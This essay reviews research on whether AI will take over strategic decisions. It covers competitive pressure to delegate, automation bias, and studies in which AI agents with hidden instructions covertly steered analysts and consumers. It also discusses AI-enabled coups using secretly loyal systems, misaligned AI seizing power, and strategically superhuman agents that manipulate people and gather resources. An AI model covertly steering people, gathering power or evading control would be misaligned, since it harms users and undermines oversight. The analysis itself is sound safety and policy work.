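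A few organisations have given AI a formal role anyway. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi company IHC appointed an AI observer to its board, without a vote. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced an AI board member that could vote, and Albania's prime minister named an AI called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. These appointments attracted a lot of publicity, but there is little evidence that they changed important decisions. Procurement consists largely of applying published criteria to bids, so even real control over it would give an AI little strategic authority.

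### The case that competition will erode human authority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone intending it. In this scenario, AI first writes emails and does administrative work, then runs complex projects, supervises departments and manages supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each step saves time or money, and firms that refuse fall behind. As business gets faster, firms need still more AI to keep up, and eventually they entrust it with critical decisions. By then people have lost the skills to regain control, and switching the AI off would take away their livelihoods.

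In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Waiting for slow human decisions would then severely hold back growth, much as the last human step does under Amdahl's law. They think someone would eventually let AI make those decisions because there would be so much growth to gain. They expect the change to be irreversible, since AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

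Both works help explain how an outcome almost nobody wants could still happen. A firm that delegates keeps most of the profit, but everyone shares the risk that AI will escape human control. Competing firms and states have no planner acting for all of humanity. In Growiec and Prettner's model, such a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might choose not to develop this kind of AI at all if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero.

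However, as Drexler argued, leaders can benefit from AI's skill without giving it the authority to decide. If a board keeps that authority and adopts every recommendation the AI makes, it loses only the time spent approving them.

### When a rival's speed forces delegation

How much that time matters depends on the decision:

| Decision | Time available | Cost of waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|
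| Shooting down a missile | Seconds to minutes | The missile may hit |
| Quoting a freight rate online | Seconds | The customer goes elsewhere |
| Opening a second front | Weeks or months of preparation | An extra day usually matters little |
| Leaving a shipping market | Months | A board meeting adds days |

Competition is likely to force delegation in the first two rows, and to a large extent it already has. In the other two, moving troops or selling ships takes so long that waiting for a human decision adds little to the total time. Some nuclear decisions also leave time for a human. A president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has only minutes, but a country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait. Even the Soviet Union, which built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders, left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker.

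Growiec and Prettner could reply that decisions that are rare now will come up more often in an economy run by AI. Suppose that every five years the shipping firm considers whether to leave a market, and its board takes two days to decide. Two days is 0.1% of that interval. If AI made everything else happen 100 times as fast, the question would come up every 18 days, and two days would be 11% of the interval. At 1,000 times the speed, the question would come up again before the board had finished.

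This is the best case for the claim that competition will lead people to hand strategic decisions to AI, but it requires an enormous acceleration. Ships would still need days or weeks to cross an ocean, and ports would take years to build. The board could also set a rule once a year instead of deciding on each market. The rule might be that the firm will leave any market that loses money for two quarters unless more than 500 jobs depend on it. AI would then apply the rule, as an air-defence system applies rules set by its commander. The directors would give up individual decisions but keep control of the aims, at least as long as they had foreseen the situations that arose.

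Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar compromise for armies. They think human approval matters more for severe or escalatory attacks than for each small engagement. If people didn't have to approve those attacks, a minor AI mistake might grow into a "flash war" before anyone could step in, much as automated trading contributed to the sudden stock market crash of May 2010. They give one of the clearest accounts of how human control erodes, but they still believe that people can and should keep the most dangerous decisions.

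### When law or agreement can prevent it

A law works best when it binds all the competitors. If every shipping firm in a country must have human directors who study major decisions, no domestic rival gains by skipping that step. Societies do leave profitable opportunities unused for a long time, which counts against Growiec and Prettner's claim that someone will always take the opportunity. Almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, for example, although many people would pay a great deal for one. But a country that allowed kidney sales would gain no power over its neighbours, whereas one that made military or economic decisions faster might.

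No court can impose the rule on states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, because each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret and would carry on too. Delegation would be even harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a president weighed a recommendation or simply signed it, or whether a software change could remove the need for a signature.

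An agreement can survive without inspections if neither side would gain much by cheating. That may be true of an agreement to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. A state with well-hidden submarines gains little from automatic launch and takes on a terrible risk of accidents, and its leaders have their own reasons for keeping the decision to themselves. Under the US-Chinese statement, both governments need only do what they probably want to do anyway. A promise to keep people in control of drones that fight one another would be much weaker, because a side could win the battle by breaking it.

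### How authority passes without a formal decision

The shipping firm could lose control of a decision while obeying every rule. Suppose its directors let AI set prices and assign ships, but reserve any decision to leave a market. The AI moves one ship at a time to a more profitable route. After two years no ships are left in the old market, the customers there have gone elsewhere, and the directors have nothing left to decide. A firm could also give AI authority over strategy without anyone proposing it, by gradually loosening its rules. It might start by requiring approval for every payment over $1 million and later raise the limit to $10 million because approvals take too long. It might also let AI proceed unless someone objects within an hour.

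People can also keep the authority to decide but routinely approve whatever the AI recommends. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that human control of military AI will shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes work accepted demonstrably incorrect automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time.

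Suppose AI recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 of them are mistakes. If officers accept 70% of the mistakes, they stop 15 and let 35 through. That is a poor safety check, but it still matters a great deal to the people near those 15 targets. If the officers also reject 5% of the 950 sound recommendations, they lose about 48 good strikes to prevent 15 bad ones. An army that counted both kinds of error equally would do better without the officers, but one that thought hitting a school was much worse than missing a launcher would keep them. As AI improves, the officers will see fewer mistakes and probably find it harder to stay alert, so the case for keeping them will increasingly depend on how bad the rare mistakes are.

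### A trial with professional analysts

Automation bias usually refers to accepting wrong answers, but strategic choices often have no clearly wrong answer. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied this situation in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data to spend about an hour using Claude Code to estimate how well an advice programme for farms had worked, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

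The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as how to measure productivity. For each one, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts chose the option picked by the coin 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the agent.

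Few of the analysts seemed to notice that they were following the agent. Only 15% mentioned it when they explained their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that the agent usually gave its view first. On 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

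The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip determined whether it favoured expanding or ending the programme, and its stance raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, which could have been luck. But its positions on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, a board could reserve the final decision for itself and an AI could still largely determine it by influencing the earlier choices.

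The 86% figure probably overstates how much experienced leaders would defer. The agent had instructions to take a side, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Because both options were defensible, the analysts lost nothing by following the agent. A director with 20 years in shipping and a bonus at stake might argue more. The trial showed that the analysts' approval was a weak sign of independent judgement, but not that their decisions were worse than they would have been without AI.

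Ordinary models also favour some options over others. Cornelißen reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same set of options in 91% of runs. If a thousand firms used it, they could all make the same choice where their own analysts would have disagreed. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture and worry that, in an army, nobody would be left to notice what the shared model had missed.

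People also follow AI towards options that are worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some of the 233 participants consulted an AI adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, the adviser shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Between 79% and 87% of the people it misled still called it helpful. Directors would presumably take more care over a fleet than over a fitness tracker, but they would find it much harder to tell which option was worse.

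Expertise seems to help people use AI more carefully. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they used an AI agent on a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. Directors could similarly write down their own view before reading the AI's, or ask it to make the best case for every option. Both would slow them down, so a firm under pressure from faster rivals might soon abandon these practices.

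### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should let AI make decisions for them. Mills reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as in the case for self-driving cars, that once AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, insisting on human control would be irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

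Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. He said he opposes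 letting AI govern but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is often desirable. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides seem closer than the headlines suggested. Amodei's earlier comments are mostly about particular kinds of decision, and they are compatible with wanting elected governments to decide where AI may act. Because AI is unpopular, his rivals have good commercial reasons to present themselves as defenders of human freedom. Amodei has equally good reasons to play down his more provocative remarks. People can also easily mistake a prediction for a recommendation. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them think it would be good.

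Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a cancer drug but much less so for the shipping firm's AI, which ended up taking the firm out of a market just by assigning ships. Wang opposes a handover, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, explains how competition could bring one about without anyone choosing it. If that is right, opposing a handover won't prevent it unless something also reduces the pressure to delegate. Amodei did suggest that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, and to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. A company that did this alone would risk falling behind, so the limits would probably have to bind its competitors too.

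## What happens if labour and research are automated before strategy?

If strategy is automated last, people will have to make larger decisions in less time, and the advice they get will have improved much less than the weapons and machines they are deciding about. Leaders of armies and firms will also need the cooperation of fewer people. If AI becomes good at strategy early, it could give people sound advice in time to help, but it could also plan its own way to power. Tools that help people forecast and compare options therefore seem worth building early, but the case for rushing to build AI agents that pursue long-term plans by themselves is much weaker.

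### New weapons, old advice

The nuclear age gives a rough idea of how far strategic thinking can lag behind technology. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945. More than 13 years later, in January 1959, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter published the best-known argument that deterrence works only if a country's forces can survive a surprise attack. Other strategists had worked out parts of this argument sooner, but it still took years to understand what one new kind of weapon meant. If weapons research had run ten times as fast and strategic thinking had not sped up, those 13 years would have brought 130 years' worth of new weapons.

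Forethought's research-first scenario, with a century of technological progress in less than a decade, moves at about that speed. Its "turbocharged economy" scenario is slower, but Forethought thinks it could still go well or badly. Society could become richer, less corrupt and more willing to invest in safety. It could also end up with a growing unemployed class, small groups making key decisions out of public view, and new technologies that trigger wars.

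The lag would be short if automated AI research soon produced AI that was good at everything, including strategy. Reed (2026) disputes this step in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automated research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by the LessWrong user benwr, describes one way the step could fail. A very fast research loop would have to do almost all its learning about people without interacting with them. For example, an AI that ran a year's worth of experiments in a week would see only a week of people's responses to it. The post calls this outcome possible in principle but implausible, but it is a version of the slow-feedback problem that already makes strategy hard to train.

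### Fewer people to persuade

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. Its summary points out that today even dictators depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse, as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when it would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

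Suppose a coup needs 20 senior officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody refuses is 12%. If loyal AI replaced 17 of the officers, that chance would rise to 73%.

The heads of an AI project might be able to seize power without openly replacing anyone, by building systems, including military robots, that are secretly loyal to them. Tom Davidson of Forethought also told Wiblin (2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*) that a power grab could start outside the army. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the interview, argues that democracy flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated citizens to compete, and that AI could reverse this.

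Forethought assumes in these scenarios that AI surpasses top experts at strategic planning as well as at weapons development and cyber offence, so they don't simply describe a world in which strategy is automated late. But loyal AI workers would be dangerous even if they were much less capable than that. A general who can already plan a coup but can't find willing soldiers needs obedient robots more than better advice. If strategic AI came late, parliaments, courts and journalists would also be no better at noticing the plot than they are now.

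It also matters which kinds of labour are automated first. People still steer most of Ukraine's supply robots, so a general with 10,000 of them would need thousands of people to cooperate. Automation of office work is much further along. A leader might therefore be able to replace officials who refuse to carry out an illegal order years before being able to replace soldiers, and would still need people to repair power stations and load ships. So the gradual dismantling of checks on power looks like a much earlier danger than a robot coup.

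A successful plotter might not keep power for long. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned AI could very easily take over instead.

### AI that can plan its way to power

An AI that became good at strategy early would pose a different danger. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr defines a "strategically superhuman" agent as one better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. This includes predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading or manipulating them, building coalitions, and gathering resources under plans that last for years and change with events.

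The post argues that AI agents could threaten humanity's existence only once they were at least as good at strategy as people, and that the danger would probably follow soon after. Such an agent wouldn't need every human ability. If it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube, it could pay or persuade someone who could. By the same reasoning, it could hire dockers to load its ships, so the slow automation of physical work would protect people less than they might hope.

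On this view, people are safe only if the agent's goals are compatible with human interests, or if they can accurately judge its abilities and enforce limits on them. benwr worries most about efforts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs most obviously require strategic skill that can compete with the best people's.

Ozzie Gooen, who has argued elsewhere that AI could automate much strategic work, objected that humanity would not have lost if he built a small agent on his laptop that failed both conditions and gave it hardly any money. The reply was that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the definition counts what an agent can do in its actual situation, including its resources. Gooen doubted that the best human groups are very powerful without resources either, though he agreed that an AI with superhuman strategy and $10 billion could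 do a fair amount of damage. He also expected the first such agents to have only a limited advantage, since people would be using other AI tools against them.

This makes the claim more reasonable but harder to use as a warning. We would learn little from a test of an AI's strategic skill unless we also knew what money, computers and people it could reach. The claim also suggests that a skilled AI strategist could be fairly safe as an adviser if it had no budget and no power to act. But a good strategist is good at acquiring both, for example by persuading a board that it needs a budget.

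Another commenter noticed that the threshold rises if people use AI to make better plans, because an agent then has to overtake the best human groups after they have improved. People might stay ahead indefinitely this way. benwr accepted the possibility but didn't rely on it, because AI agents could use most of the same tools.

### Which strategic questions can wait?

People who study AI strategy have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether AI will become good at it early or late. In February 2026 Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, published the forum essay *Which questions can't we punt?*, which recommends postponing as much as possible. There are more open questions than people can study, and at some point AI will greatly increase how much work anyone can do on them, so a year spent today on a question that could have waited might turn out to have been worth very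 little. Vaintrob would therefore concentrate on decisions that people must make before that help arrives, and on ways to bring it forward or improve it. She would also do some work on basic concepts, since AI might learn to do research within an existing set of ideas before it learns to devise better ones.

Under this rule, strategists would take only a quick first look at how to divide galaxies and what legal rights superintelligent agents should have, in case the help never comes, and leave the rest to their successors. They would keep working on laws for weaker agents, and on which checks and balances will fail as AI takes over more of society's work. According to the essay, there is also relatively little reason to work directly now on coups that only much stronger AI would make possible, although it may be worth building coalitions against them. Waiting may be a mistake with armies,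 because they keep equipment for decades. If secret loyalties in military robots are hard to detect, inspections should be demanded before an army buys the robots.

The essay counts the early period as ending a month or two after people's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Its central guess is that this will take about five years, until early 2031, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. The essay says the order in which capabilities will arrive is unknown. If strategic research comes late, an enormous amount could happen before the period ends. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. If both forecasts are right, people will have automated AI research for three or four years before they have comparable help with strategy.

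### What a chance of later help is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the argument would work if people could be sure of the later help. He supposed instead that there was a 50% chance of AI doing over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needed the answer, and a 50% chance of it adding nothing appreciable. In the first case, work done today would keep less than 1% of its value, and in the second it would keep all of it. Using 1% for the first case, the expected value is

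(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.5

or about half of what the work would be worth if no AI help were coming. With a 90% chance of help, the sum is

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.11

so the work is worth roughly a tenth as much.

Halving a project's value often won't change what someone should do, because their best project on a late question can easily be more than twice as valuable as their best on an early one. Ord therefore treats the chance of later help as an important factor in choosing questions, but wouldn't use it to rule any out.

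He also applied this to a whole field. Suppose that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same amount of value, so that an extra hour is worth half as much once people have done twice the work. The field should then put half as much work into a late question with a 50% chance of AI help as into an equally important early one, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90%. If 100 researchers were divided between the two questions, 33 would work on the late one in the first case and 9 in the second, which is a good deal more than a quick first look in either case.

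Ord noted that his all-or-nothing assumption might affect the result. Under the same rule about extra hours, if AI only tripled the total work on a question, work done today would keep about a third of its value. Partial help from AI is therefore a much weaker reason to wait.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who works on these questions with Vaintrob, accepted the arithmetic but disagreed with Ord's framing. He argued that anyone working on a late question now is preparing for a future in which AI help doesn't come in time, so they should ask how much good they could do in that future. Suppose help is 90% likely, but without it careful early work would matter five times as much because so few people had done any. The work would then be worth about half the original estimate instead of a tenth. If that future were already beyond saving, the work would be worth even less than a tenth. Cotton-Barratt thought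 futures without timely help looked significantly worse, but he didn't know whether people could do more good in those futures or in ones where help arrives in time. He suggested they might do best by making timely help more likely, and Ord agreed that this could be very important.

They still disagreed about how confident anyone can be that the help will come. Cotton-Barratt thought the chance could easily exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the moon. Ord thought few questions would reach 90%, because outside researchers might not have access to the best AI and might need answers early, since new ideas take time to spread. AI's engineering ability might also improve rapidly well before its conceptual and philosophical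 ability does, which is much the same as the three-stage order.

The evidence so far supports each view on different questions. AI already forecasts short-range public events about as well as professionals, so spending years preparing such forecasts by hand would be odd. But most models did little better than chance at picking the better of two AI safety proposals, and choosing research directions is closer to what Ord meant.

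Better thinking later also can't make up for slow physical preparation. A country that waits for AI to design its defence against engineered diseases will still have to build the monitoring stations. And people may want to answer some questions themselves even if AI could answer them well. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* separates questions that people ought to answer from questions that AI can safely answer for them, and warns against mistaking either kind for the other.

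### Should anyone speed up AI for strategy?

Forethought suggests that people could influence the order of automation by investing more in some uses of AI and slowing the adoption of others. It thinks a sudden intelligence explosion in an otherwise unchanged world would be unusually dangerous, and that it would generally be better if tools that help people understand their situation and coordinate came first.

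Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches what some of these might be. People could get superforecaster-level probabilities as easily as they search the web, and call up scenarios to explore the likely consequences of a choice. Everyone could also have professional-grade political analysis based on public information, which would make it harder for the powerful to hide self-serving decisions. The research group AI Impacts had similar hopes for its essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, in which Ruthenis won a prize. The organisers expected AI to create many unfamiliar, high-stakes decisions, and thought that how well people made them would eventually depend on the quality and reach of automated thinking.

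If strategic skill is the last thing a dangerous AI lacks, developers shouldn't hurry to supply it. This worry about strategically superhuman agents counts against advisory tools only if an adviser's skill carries over to an agent. To some extent it does, since prediction is one of the skills on benwr's list and a developer could easily connect a forecasting system to an agent. But forecasting systems that match professionals already exist, so withholding public tools based on them would deprive people of help without keeping the skill from agents. Developers have a much better reason to go slowly in developing AI that can persuade people or gather resources over several years, because an adviser can be useful without these skills and AI agents have yet to show that they are good at them.

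Supporters of early tools also assume that the tools will arrive before the largest changes, that leaders will listen to them, and that using them will improve people's judgement. The last is doubtful if the tools do all the thinking because, as Harford argued, much of the value of forecasting lies in the process. A reader with experience of scenario planning made a similar point to Forethought. Many British officials receive some training in scenario planning, which could seem an unnecessary expense if they could get four options from a computer.

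Who has access to the tools may matter even more. Vaintrob shares the worry that a transformation in how people understand the world could go badly, and thinks the outcome depends partly on who gets the tools and who adopts them. Software that helps citizens coordinate could also help plotters collude. A president could more easily dismantle the checks on the office with excellent forecasts of how judges, generals and protesters would react, particularly if none of those people could see the same forecasts.
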